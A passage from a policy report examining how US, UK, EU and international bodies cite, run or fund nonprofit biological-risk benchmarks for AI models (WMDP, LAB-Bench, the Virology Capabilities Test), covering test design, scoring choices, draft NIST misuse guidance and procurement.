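The other LAB-Bench citation is in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, but it concerns how to write test questions. The institute advises test-writers to include plausible wrong answers so that a model cannot succeed by elimination, and to check the format against open-ended versions of some questions. FutureHouse had reported that some models scored above chance on LAB-Bench by ruling out unlikely answers. The citation is closest to the "evidence" level, because deleting it would remove the support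 for the institute's concern about elimination. But it supports only a point about test design, and the institute does not base any statement about biological danger on a LAB-Bench score.

The biological appendix describes automated benchmarks as standardised sets of questions, usually hundreds or thousands of them, but doesn't name any. It does cite examples of uplift studies, from OpenAI and RAND. The cybersecurity appendix does name benchmarks, and cites two collections of capture-the-flag challenges as widely used. These challenges are hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text.

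The second draft names no test as a measure of hazardous biological knowledge. Part of the reason may be that such knowledge is harder to test safely than hacking. The institute says evaluators can let a model attack realistic computer systems in isolation, where it does no harm. In biology, it urges organisations to weigh the scientific value of each measurement against the risk of revealing sensitive information.

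### Five relations between a test and the danger

The institute's more lasting contribution may be its five categories for how a test task relates to the misuse that officials worry about. A task's category affects how much a test result can show. The institute did not classify the three nonprofit tests, so this report applies the institute's definitions to them in the last column.

| Relation to the misuse task | The institute's example | Where the three tests fit |
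|---|---|---|
| Close match: essentially the same task | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | None |
| Safe proxy: the same skills applied to something harmless | Helping a person synthesise a safe agent that resembles a dangerous one | None |
| Subtask: one step of the misuse task | Novices using a model to carry out difficult steps of a biological protocol | Some WMDP questions cover knowledge needed for single steps |
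| Similar capabilities: experts think the task draws on similar skills | Studying harmless use of a model in real biology laboratories | The Virology Capabilities Test; LAB-Bench's questions on protocols, sequences and cloning |
| Simpler than the misuse task | A science question set much easier than making new discoveries | Most of WMDP; LAB-Bench's questions on papers, figures and tables |

The institute's first draft offers some official support for putting WMDP in the bottom row. It cites WMDP when describing "simpler tasks that would be easier for the model" than the capabilities of concern. The institute had not yet set out the five relations, but this description plainly matches the last one.

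Failing a simpler task is more informative than passing it, but only under two assumptions. The first is that the task really is easier for the model. Language models are strong on recall but can stumble on things a laboratory technician finds obvious, so a ranking of difficulty based on human experience may be wrong for them. The second is that the model failed because it lacked the ability. A model may also score badly because it refused to answer or because the tester used poor prompts. The institute therefore tells developers to get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. In biology, it wants them to take particular care not to conclude wrongly that a dangerous capability is missing.

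Tests of subtasks support a somewhat stronger inference. An attacker has to complete every necessary step, so a model's failure on one step is good evidence that it could not help with the whole process, unless the attacker can get past that step without the model. Success on one step does not show that the model could help with the others. The institute also notes that models cannot directly supply laboratories, equipment or materials, however well they answer questions about using them.

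When a test measures a capability similar to the one needed for misuse, the usefulness of its results depends on how similar the two are. If the test is only distantly related to the misuse task, the institute thinks its results are usable only where a large error would be acceptable, such as in setting a cautious upper limit on what a model can do. It recommends checking the relationship with scientific and national security experts. This check is a burden for a developer that wants to rely on LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse did not design with attackers in mind.

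The Virology Capabilities Test fits the institute's description of what needs measuring better than either test the institute cited. The draft lists "multimodal laboratory troubleshooting", meaning troubleshooting from images as well as text, among capabilities with both valuable and dangerous uses. A few months later, SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures almost exactly this skill within virology. They left out overtly hazardous material, so most of the questions call on skills similar to an attacker's but are not themselves steps in an attack. No official named the test, although it filled a gap the institute had described.

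The same list includes weaponisation and dissemination, which the institute classes as predominantly harmful and which a developer would miss even by using all three tests. WMDP's builders mostly avoided questions about releasing pandemic agents, and the other two tests concern laboratory and research skills. The institute says a comprehensive assessment requires evaluation along the whole path from idea to release, and it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

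### The warning about simpler tasks

In the biological appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that tasks strictly simpler than misuse "often have limited utility in certain risk scenarios" because the best models often match human experts on them. It cites OpenAI's system card for o1 and two government evaluations of new models as support. It allows exceptions, especially for designing dangerous agents and testing them on a computer.

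The warning seems to conflict with the advice to start with cheap tests, which remains in the main text of the same draft. The two are compatible because the value of an easy test depends on the model. A small model may fail it, so the test is still a cheap way to screen weaker models. The leading models that most concern governments will probably pass, so the result no longer settles anything about them and the developer has to pay for better tests anyway.

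By early 2025, the best published WMDP scores were far above the expert baseline, so the filter would nearly always give the same result for leading models. If the institute had kept its WMDP citation, it would have recommended the test in one part of the document and cast doubt on its usefulness in another. This makes a deliberate removal more plausible but does not come close to proving it.

The draft also describes using question sets to compare one model with another. A developer that cannot afford laboratory work may compare its model with an existing one whose risks are better understood. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A provides "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis". If model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable.

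The example is weaker than the method it illustrates, because model B could score considerably lower than a dangerous model A and still help an attacker. The comparison would be more reassuring if the laboratory studies had found that A gave little help and B scored lower still. It also requires scores on the troubleshooting questions to track success in the laboratory, which someone has to establish by experiment. A test like SecureBio's could still be useful in a developer's procedure if used suitably, because it does not have to measure danger on an absolute scale.

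### The hope for shared benchmarks

The institute lists standardisation among the opportunities in measuring biological risk. It argues that evaluation frameworks are becoming more alike, which allows systematic assessment through "shared benchmarks and validated methodologies". It does not identify a benchmark that developers should share or propose a procedure for validating one.

The draft says that independent evaluators can help define standards for managing misuse risk and formalise the evaluation process. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety fit that description. American officials were thus open to nonprofit tests becoming common measures, but they went no further than saying so.

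The draft's advice on record-keeping favours open tests. It suggests that developers document a representative sample of the data they used and describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it. This is easier with WMDP than with the Virology Capabilities Test, because access to the latter is restricted. The institute also accepts that developers should withhold details that would endanger public safety, so its advice still allows restricted tests, and a shared benchmark could be one that several approved organisations use but that is not public.

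The draft also gives advice on what makes a good biological test, and none of the three tests follows all of it. The institute considers a strong comparison with human experts crucial and recommends giving the experts incentives and access to all relevant tools. SecureBio's comparison with virologists comes closest to this advice, while LAB-Bench's human baseline is uneven and the WMDP paper has none. The institute also prefers open-ended questions because they resemble the way people use a model, but all three tests rely largely on questions with set answer options.

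A developer following this guidance would do well to give more weight to the advice on quality than to the tests named in the endnotes. The institute suggests that developers explain which of the five relations each evaluation has to misuse and why its results are informative. A developer who runs LAB-Bench because NIST cited it would still need to write that explanation.

### What the disclaimer changes

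Both drafts open with a disclaimer that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement by NIST. NIST writes that it identifies certain equipment, software and materials "in order to specify the experimental procedure adequately", but the guidelines report no experiment. The wording would suit a laboratory paper better. It is identical in both drafts, which suggests that it is standard text not written with benchmarks in mind.

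A determined advocate could argue that the disclaimer does not cover an academic paper in an endnote, because a paper is neither software nor material. This would matter little, since even without a disclaimer LAB-Bench would be an unexplained addition to an example in an appendix to voluntary guidance. The disclaimer rules out the inference that the institute compared the available tests and found the named ones best.

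A citation can have practical influence despite the disclaimer. A developer with no biologists on its staff needs to find tests, and the endnotes of a government document are an obvious place to look. The draft also puts mild pressure on developers to follow the practices it lists, because a developer that relies on an alternative can record why it works at least as well. This pressure applies to practices such as evaluating a model's capabilities before release, but not to every test mentioned as an illustration, so a developer that tests thoroughly without LAB-Bench does not need to explain the omission.

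### What commenters asked for, and what changed

The institute invited comments on the first draft until 9 September 2024. Commenters included research nonprofits, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and trade groups, which had an interest in protecting their members from burdensome guidance. Several of their points affect how far a benchmark can be relied on.

In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, approved of the first draft's attention to how hard misuse risk is to measure. MIRI also called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second draft kept its focus on deliberate misuse.

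The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted the institute to recognise the current limits of measurement. It proposed that the institute offer technical guidance where this existed and label the remaining practices "aspirational". This is reasonable in biology, where a developer told to measure the risk of weapons development might find no validated way to do it. The proposal would also benefit companies that preferred not to be held to the guidance. SIIA also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

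The second draft moved partway towards that position. Its opening sentence describes the guidelines as "voluntary", which the first draft's opening sentence did not. The drafters added a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with existing science, and that the practices may then only help an organisation make progress towards them. They also added material on how the guidelines apply to models that anyone can download. The AI Alliance, another commenter, later claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. NIST did not match its revisions to individual comments, so it is hard to tell how much any one group influenced them.

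In its notice of the new draft, NIST also highlighted a clearer emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A model that answers a test question correctly may add no danger if an attacker could have found the answer in a textbook. This objection applies less to the virology test's "Google-proof" questions than to recall questions.

Two less prominent changes matter more for the status of named tests. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised organisations to define a risk threshold for each way malicious actors might misuse a model, and suggested documenting how a model's estimated risks compared with "common benchmarks, where available". In the second draft, it replaced the practice on thresholds with one on matching safeguards to expected capabilities, and dropped the line about common benchmarks. The thresholds had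 applied to a company's own risk estimates, not to test scores. But because the first draft included both thresholds and common benchmarks, a later version could have attached consequences to test results. The second draft is further from doing that, even though it contains far more about testing.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST also published a Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, to accompany its AI Risk Management Framework, which WMDP's builders had said they hoped to inform. NIST released the final version of the profile on 26 July 2024, the same day as the first draft of AI 800-1, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

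When the profile was published, the Virology Capabilities Test was not yet public and LAB-Bench was only days old, so WMDP is the only one of the three that the profile's drafters had much opportunity to consider. Both drafts of AI 800-1 refer developers to the profile for general advice on managing risk, but neither describes it as containing a test of hazardous knowledge. A claim that the profile recommends WMDP would therefore have to rest on its own wording.

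### What became of AI 800-1

The comment period on the second draft ended as planned on 15 March 2025, even though Executive Order 14110, one of the bases for the guidelines, had been rescinded. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had also based the guidelines on the National AI Initiative Act and on a national security memorandum of October 2024, which required the institute to issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks.

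NIST last updated its notice of the second draft on 4 February 2025, and the notice still invites comments by the March deadline. In an update added in March 2026, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidelines as an active initiative as of 14 August 2025. Neither source mentions a final version. The institute had by then become CAISI, under an administration with different priorities, and it is unclear whether anyone there still intends to finish the document. Until a final text appears, a citation of AI 800-1 should say that it is a draft and give the month, because whether it names WMDP depends on the draft.

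## Tests run by government institutes

US AISI cited LAB-Bench in only two endnotes of its January 2025 draft, but it had already run the test on two AI models before their release. Working with its British counterpart, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. This counts as use as an instrument on the six-level scale.

An institute that runs a test, rather than only citing one, must choose which questions to include, what software the model may use, how to word the prompts and how many attempts to allow. Any of these choices can change the score, and in the joint tests some also changed the conclusion. The institute then publishes the result under its own name, so a score on FutureHouse's questions becomes a finding of the US government.

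### The joint tests of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on the upgraded Claude in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. In December US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second report, on o1. Before each model's release, the institutes had access for a limited period, ran separate tests and shared their first findings with the developer. Both institutes tested biology, but only US AISI published its results. UK AISI stated in both reports that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time".

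All of US AISI's published biology results came from LAB-Bench, but anyone who looked for official use of the test only in the shorter summaries on NIST's website would conclude that there was none. For example, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the questions only as "multiple-choice research task questions" and does not mention LAB-Bench or FutureHouse.

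US AISI used the public part of LAB-Bench and took its main results from five of the eight question sets, or 1,166 of the 1,967 public questions. It thought three of the five might be particularly relevant to biological risk: SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences), CloningScenarios (molecular cloning) and ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols). The other two concern figures and tables in research papers. US AISI ran the remaining three sets only when it repeated FutureHouse's original experiment.

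US AISI said it chose LAB-Bench because the questions resemble practical research. It argued that most public benchmarks test textbook knowledge, including published information on pathogens, and that leading models already matched or nearly matched experts on many of them. A slightly higher score on such a test would provide little information about risk. US AISI did not name WMDP, but the description fits most of WMDP's biology questions. Two months later, WMDP was missing from the second draft of the misuse guidelines. US AISI's argument makes it more likely that the drafters removed WMDP on purpose, though they may have had another reason.

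US AISI presented the biology scores as bar charts, so its written comparisons with human experts are safer to cite than percentages estimated from the bars. FutureHouse recruited these experts for its original baseline.

| Question set | Questions | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Well below experts without tools, slightly above them with tools | Below experts without tools, close to them with tools |
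| CloningScenarios | 33 | Well below experts; tools made no clear difference | Below experts on single attempts; about equal when US AISI took the most common of 20 answers |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Well below experts | Below experts |
| FigQA | 181 | Well below experts | Below experts |
| TableQA | 244 | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |

### How the set-up changed the results

FutureHouse had let people use tools but had not given the models any. For the sequence and cloning questions, US AISI made the comparison fairer by giving the models a Python interpreter, which runs short programs, with packages for handling DNA sequences and simulating cloning. On SeqQA, this moved the same Claude model from well below the experts to slightly above them on the same questions. An official who saw only the first result would have concluded that Claude could not outperform a specialist.

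To get this result, US AISI staff ran trials, read the logs, identified common errors in how the model used the tools, and adjusted the set-up. A tester with less time might have recorded a lower score and attributed it to the model's limited ability. Where tools made a large difference, US AISI considered the results with tools more realistic, because people who use AI models often have similar software.

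The o1 test shows how hard it is to compare models tested a month apart. US AISI gave o1 a slightly longer list of packages, but o1 still seemed to do worse than the experts on SeqQA, where Claude had done better than them. This does not establish that o1 was worse at working with sequences, because the early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their software to help o1 recover from errors, but for the first test they had tuned it particularly to Claude. Both reports warn that the comparisons cannot reliably rank the models.

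The number of attempts also mattered. On the cloning questions, US AISI ran o1 20 times and counted its most common answer. Suppose a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Its most common answer over 20 attempts will usually be right, even though a single attempt usually won't be. A user could do the same without knowing the answer, so this is a reasonable measure of the help they could get from the model. US AISI did not repeat the exercise on SeqQA because of the cost of running 600 questions so many times.

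With this method o1 reached "about human expert level" on CloningScenarios, which is the most alarming phrase in the biology results and also one of the least secure. The set has only 33 questions. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the spread of scores across questions divided by the square root of the number of questions (or, in the second report, of that number minus one). For a model that gets half of the questions right on one attempt, this gives:

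√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percentage points

The same calculation for the 600 SeqQA questions gives about 2 points. The human baseline for cloning is also the weakest in LAB-Bench.

US AISI made the models answer every question, whereas FutureHouse had let its experts abstain. To make the scores comparable, US AISI credited the experts with the success rate of a random guess on each question they had skipped. If an expert answered 45 of 100 four-option questions correctly and skipped 40, FutureHouse's accuracy measure would give 45% and US AISI's would give 55%, because guessing on the 40 should yield about 10 more correct answers. This adjustment gives the experts fair credit for guessing, but it doesn't show what they would have scored if they had worked through the long cloning problems.

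For o1, US AISI also tested FutureHouse's concern that models succeed by ruling out unlikely answers. It rewrote five kinds of SeqQA question, 40 of each, so that the model had to supply the answer instead of choosing from options. Scores were generally lower in this format, except on a task that involved counting the fragments produced by cutting a DNA sequence, where the options seem to have given little help. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a DNA length of 379. The new format removed the benefit of elimination, but it also gave no credit for answers that might be close enough for some laboratory work.

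A month after this experiment, US AISI advised other test-writers to check multiple-choice questions against open-ended versions. The institute probably learned more about testing than about the danger of either model from running LAB-Bench, and it included some of what it learned in the guidance.

### From a score to a government finding

US AISI considered multiple-choice tests most useful when a model fell far short of trained people. Once a model matched them, it wanted other evidence, ideally from uplift studies in a laboratory. It remained uncertain how o1's abilities might translate into real-world risk. In the Claude report, it added that it had tested only practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons or the ability to help with plainly dangerous work. The first biology results that the two institutes published from joint testing therefore included no questions written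 to measure weapons knowledge.

Both reports begin with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or suitable for release. They also include NIST's usual statement that naming a product does not imply endorsement. This statement fits better here than in the misuse guidelines, because the institutes used the named products in an experiment.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used the findings more boldly. Its commentary *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* said the Claude results on biology and safeguards revealed "significant shortcomings" that raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". It also highlighted Claude's performance with bioinformatic tools. The institutes had reported in their summary that the tools raised Claude's performance, "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines". In the technical report, Claude exceeded the expert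 baseline on only one question set, SeqQA, and by a small margin. Those questions cover ordinary sequence analysis, which an attacker might need but which thousands of students also learn. The commentary would have carried less weight if it had cited FutureHouse instead of the institutes for the same score.

A government can also bring in expertise that most nonprofits lack. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with the biology tests. For the cybersecurity tests, government experts read records of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Such a review could be very useful for LAB-Bench, because the main doubt about it as a security test is whether its tasks resemble anything an attacker would do.

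### After the joint tests

LAB-Bench did not remain informative for long. US AISI found Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 weaker than the experts on ProtocolQA, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had almost matched the experts. By US AISI's own reasoning, multiple-choice questions were no longer enough at that point. The results for the two earlier models are now useful mainly as a record of how a government used the test.

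Since US AISI became CAISI, it has paid for biological evaluations as well as using free ones. SecureBio (2026) describes an award from CAISI as its first major government contract for such work. FutureHouse, by contrast, had published LAB-Bench for anyone to use. A government that pays for an evaluation can ask for questions on the threats that concern it most and keep them private.

The award does not show that CAISI has run the Virology Capabilities Test, because a contract of this kind could pay for new questions, expert advice or access to existing questions.

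### UK AISI's private tests and public library

In the joint reports, US AISI described its question sets, tools and scoring over several pages, but UK AISI gave neither the methods nor the findings of its biology tests. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports whether UK AISI used any nonprofit's questions or whether its findings agreed with US AISI's.

UK AISI was much more open about its cybersecurity tests. Of the 47 challenges it used, 15 came from a public competition and 32 were private, written by its own staff and outside experts. The public challenges came with records of how human competitors had performed, which helped reviewers judge their difficulty. The private ones let UK AISI test specific ways a model might be misused and made it less likely that the model had seen the tasks during training.

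UK AISI kept most of its private cyber tasks secret but published short descriptions of some of them, along with the scale its reviewers used to grade difficulty, which runs from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. It could similarly state the skill and level of training that a private biology test requires without revealing a dangerous question. Biology may call for more caution, because even a list of skills could point an attacker to the hard parts of the work, but the institute could still publish some information about the test without publishing the questions.

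UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a wider scope than the joint reports. It focuses on leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025 and is meant to show the direction of progress, so one new model's results matter less. To measure a trend, a government needs to put the same questions to successive models. It also has good reason to keep them private, because a question that leaks into training data during the period can create a false trend. Anyone citing a biology trend from such a report should identify the question set behind it, since readers may otherwise assume that the numbers come from a well-known public test such as WMDP.

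UK AISI has publicly done more to make tests easy to run than to recommend any of them. It created Inspect, a free software framework for evaluating models, and counted more than 50 contributors to it, including people from other governments' institutes and leading AI companies. UK AISI also worked with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact to create *Inspect Evals*, a library of tests that run on Inspect. The wider research community contributes the tests.

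Inspect Evals includes two nonprofit tests and lists one of them, WMDP, under "Safeguards". The category suits WMDP's use in unlearning research, where a company might check whether it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. It is a poorer fit when a government wants to measure what hazardous knowledge a model has, because that is a capability. The label does not show which tests UK AISI's own biology team uses.

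The library may still affect practice, because testers who install the same package start with the same questions, prompts and scoring. This removes some of the variation that makes published scores hard to compare. US AISI also used the framework for the o1 tests, adapting a public set of hacking challenges and a set of machine-learning tasks to run on Inspect. If governments do converge on a common practice, they may begin by using the same software to run tests while still choosing different questions.

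### The EU AI Office pays for tests

The EU AI Office has gone further than either institute by publicly tendering for the evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* was a call for bids in six lots. The first covered CBRN risks, the next four covered other particular risks, and the sixth covered software and computing support for running evaluations. The Commission wanted outside help monitoring developers' compliance with the AI Act and assessing the risks their models pose.

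The budget changed between announcements. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total for all six lots as €9.08 million. A later notice, dated 10 July 2025 on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), gave an estimated value of €9.33 million and a deadline of 25 August. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety organisations to bid, listed the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at €1.8 million. These figures are budgets, so the winning bid may have been lower.

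FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, announced in February 2026 that it would lead the winning consortium. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists its partners as SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for threat expertise, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. The announcement does not state the sum awarded or name any losing bidders, so it is hard to judge how much competition there was.

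If the three-year contract is worth close to the €1.8 million budget, the six organisations in the consortium will share about €600,000 a year to cover four kinds of threat. WMDP alone cost more than $200,000 to develop, and it required no laboratory work or regular briefings. The tender also covers uplift studies on request, and these studies can be expensive. The AI Office may therefore have to rely heavily on existing tests.

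The Commission's contractors are to bring publicly available evaluations into a common framework and develop new tools that are "private to the Commission". They will also hold workshops to describe how harm might occur and propose risk thresholds, test models adversarially, and brief the Commission on new developments.

SecureBio's listed tasks include integrating established evaluations, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and building new tests for threats that current ones miss. This is the clearest link so far between the Virology Capabilities Test and a public authority with power over AI companies. The test's dataset is restricted, which does not fit easily with the Commission's wish to include publicly available evaluations. However, the Commission may have meant existing tests that others can obtain, and a restricted dataset would then qualify.

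The AI Office will use the Virology Capabilities Test as a measuring tool. Developers would not have to run the test themselves, and no score would automatically count as a breach of the law. But the consortium is also helping to draft thresholds. If the AI Office announced that it would demand safeguards when a model reached a certain score, the test would become a formal reference point.

AI companies buy licences to SecureBio's tests and pay it to assess their models, and it now also helps a regulator assess the same companies. Its tasks for the Commission include quality assurance and comparisons between models and human experts. The AI Office will presumably need someone else to look for faults in the Virology Capabilities Test, because SecureBio built it and has an interest in the result. But few organisations know both virology and language models well enough, and excluding everyone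 who had worked with AI companies might leave the AI Office with little expertise to hire. Publishing who reviewed each test would be an easy way to partly address this conflict of interest.

### What outsiders can check

Governments have used, or arranged to use, tests that vary widely in how much of them is public. The table compares what outsiders can check about each test.

| What an outsider may want to know | Public test, such as LAB-Bench | Restricted test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test | Test private to a government |
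|---|---|---|---|
| Are the questions and answers sound? | Anyone can download them and look | Only approved users can look | Only people the government admits can look |
| Would a second tester get the same score? | Anyone with the model can try | Approved users can try | Nobody outside can try |
| Had the model seen the questions in training? | Quite possible, and hard to rule out | Less likely; the builder can look for leaks | Least likely if the government guards the questions |
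| Do the questions match a real threat? | Anyone can judge | Outsiders can judge from published examples | Outsiders depend on the official description |

US AISI published enough detail about its LAB-Bench tests for others to repeat them fairly closely. It listed the software packages, the scoring rules and the setting that controls how random the models' answers are. Others could not repeat the tests exactly, because the institutes had used pre-release versions of the models. But a researcher who doubted the SeqQA result could run the same 600 questions on the released Claude with the same packages and see whether the tools helped as much.

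US AISI could also have asked FutureHouse to help with the weakness in the third row by checking the scores against the private part of LAB-Bench. That check would have shown whether prior exposure to the public questions had inflated the scores, and FutureHouse could have run it without showing the private questions to the government or the developer.

The joint reports also show how private tests can leave readers unable to resolve a discrepancy. In the technical report on o1, UK AISI's main finding is that the model solved 46% of the apprentice-level cyber challenges, the same share as the best comparison model. The summary on NIST's website gives 36% for o1 and 46% for the best comparison model. One of the o1 figures may be a slip, but most of UK AISI's challenges were private, so a reader cannot rerun the test to find out whether o1 matched the best comparison model or lagged behind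 it.

For biology, the best arrangement may be the mix of open and private tests that UK AISI used in cybersecurity. A government could publish its results on an open test, which outsiders can repeat, alongside a summary score on private questions about the threats that concern it most. If a model did well on the open test and badly on the private one, officials would have reason to suspect that it had memorised answers, though the private questions might also be harder. The Commission's contractors are to create a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. If the Commission publishes these, outsiders will at least see how it turns a private test score into a judgement about a model.

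## Tests cited as evidence in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is an expert summary of published research and involves no new testing of AI models. It can mention a nonprofit's test or base a claim on the test's scores, but it cannot require anyone to run the test. Its section on biological misuse named no test in May 2024, but by February 2026 the key points at the start of the equivalent section included a result from the Virology Capabilities Test.

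### The interim report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio et al., 2024) found no "clear current threat" from general-purpose AI in biology. The few available studies did not clearly show that a model helped malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet did. The report did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there was too little scientific work on them.

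WMDP had been public for two months by then. The section probably omits it because the team was asking whether people with a model do better than people with a search engine, and a multiple-choice test cannot answer that. In a footnote, the team doubted that statistical significance was a good measure of a model's risk, even in studies that compare people directly. It also thought it would be hard to determine the point at which easier access to information becomes dangerous.

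The interim report also noted that experts disagreed about how much AI could help with practical laboratory troubleshooting compared with internet search. They agreed that models that could process images and video would help more, but nobody had tested this. A nonprofit filled this gap about a year later with the Virology Capabilities Test, which has image-based troubleshooting questions.

### The first full report

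The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., January 2025) found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons. Most of the new evidence about language models came from OpenAI's own tests of o1. Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to ones written by people with doctorates 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. The model's accuracy in finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.

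A chart in the same section shows language models' scores on six kinds of question about biological weapons, all taken from OpenAI. The largest gain it highlights is on questions about releasing a weapon, where accuracy rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 80% for o1. The main text appears to describe the same 80% as "success" in a simulated delivery task. Someone who read only the text might think a model had worked through a simulation, but the chart shows the percentage of correct answers. The International AI Safety Report does warn that details of these tests were unavailable and that it was unclear how well they captured the practical difficulties.

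The text of the section does not mention WMDP or LAB-Bench. It includes a claim that GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of questions relevant to biological weapons. That range does not match GPT-4's score of 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions, though the claim could be mistaken for a WMDP result.

The International AI Safety Report said that its chart was limited to a handful of tasks because the field had "few standardised benchmarks". This suggests that the report team did not consider WMDP, then ten months old, the standard measure. The team may also have relied on OpenAI for practical reasons, since the company could test o1 before almost anyone else. US AISI published LAB-Bench results for o1 in December 2024, probably too late for the report to include them.

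### The Key Updates

The team issued shorter Key Updates rather than wait a year for the next full report. The first appeared on 15 October 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly publication could not keep up with changes in AI and its risks.

The Australian government published that update on its website. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) introduces it as the work of independent experts and names Liming Zhu as Australia's representative on the advisory panel. The update's scientific claims are therefore not findings of the Australian government, and citations of the page should credit them to the update.

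Faster publication is especially useful for test scores. SecureBio reported o3's result on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, ten months before the second full report appeared. By April 2026, at least two newer models had outscored every virologist in SecureBio's comparison.

### What the second report cites

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in February 2026, drawing on evidence published before December 2025. Its Section 2.1.4 covers biological and chemical risks. The table shows where test results appear in this section and its two predecessors.

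| Edition | Test | Claim it supports | Where the reference leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None named | None | No test |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's tests of o1 | Language models have improved quickly at tasks related to biological weapons | A 2024 OpenAI document |
| February 2026 | Virology Capabilities Test | Models can troubleshoot laboratory errors and supply some tacit knowledge; o3 outperforms 94% of experts; AI may give substantially more help than the internet alone | The test's own paper |
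| February 2026 | WMDP's biology questions, parts of LAB-Bench and the virology test's text-only questions | Models can provide information relevant to making weapons | Justen's comparison of 27 models, not the tests' own papers |
| February 2026 | Benchmarks in a chart of progress over time | The best models approach or exceed expert performance on a range of tasks | Four system or model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

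The Virology Capabilities Test is the only one of the three nonprofit tests whose own paper the section cites. The text refers to it only as "one study" or as one of several "new benchmarks", and its name appears only in the reference list.

Its paper appears in four places, but it is not equally important as evidence in each. In one, it is among seven references for the statement that models can give detailed instructions and troubleshoot laboratory errors. The other six would still support the statement without it, so this is closer to a mention than to evidence. The paper is the only reference for the sentence about the 94%, so there it clearly serves as evidence.

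The International AI Safety Report makes its boldest use of the virology test near the end of the section, where it says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can provide substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone. It cites the test together with system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. The test supports this claim only indirectly. SecureBio let its virologists use the internet, and o3 still did better, which suggests that the model had answers that experts could not easily find online. But SecureBio did not test whether people did better with the model's help. Of the cited sources, Anthropic's card comes closest to doing this, because it reports an uplift study.

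The section cites WMDP and LAB-Bench only indirectly, through Justen's comparison, which is one of seven references for the statement about instructions and troubleshooting. The text does not mention the individual tests he ran. This is the weakest form of official use, and saying that the International AI Safety Report "relies on WMDP" would overstate it.

The chart of progress is an example of citation through companies. Its caption describes benchmarks "designed to resemble" tasks in weapons development and credits the companies' cards as its sources. If a company had run a nonprofit's test, the caption would still credit the company's document. Each line on the chart shows the best result so far as a percentage of the experts' score, so 100% means a model has matched the experts. Experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test, for example, so a model could reach 100% on such a scale while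 getting more than three-quarters of the questions wrong.

No nonprofit chemistry test appears in the section. Justen used only WMDP's biology questions, not its 412 chemistry questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that chemical risk evaluations have received less attention than biological risk evaluations.

### What the asterisks mean

In the second report, an asterisk on a reference number marks the source as "industry-affiliated", meaning that a for-profit AI company published it or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. All four cards behind the chart have asterisks, but the papers on the Virology Capabilities Test and on Justen's comparison do not.

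When a nonprofit and a company write a test together, the mark therefore depends on what share of the paper's authors work for AI companies. The virology paper has nine authors, so under the rule no more than four of them can have worked for AI companies. A paper with five company authors out of ten would also go unmarked, because five is not more than half. The WMDP paper had more than 50 authors, and Scale AI's part in it would lead to an asterisk only if company staff made up the majority.

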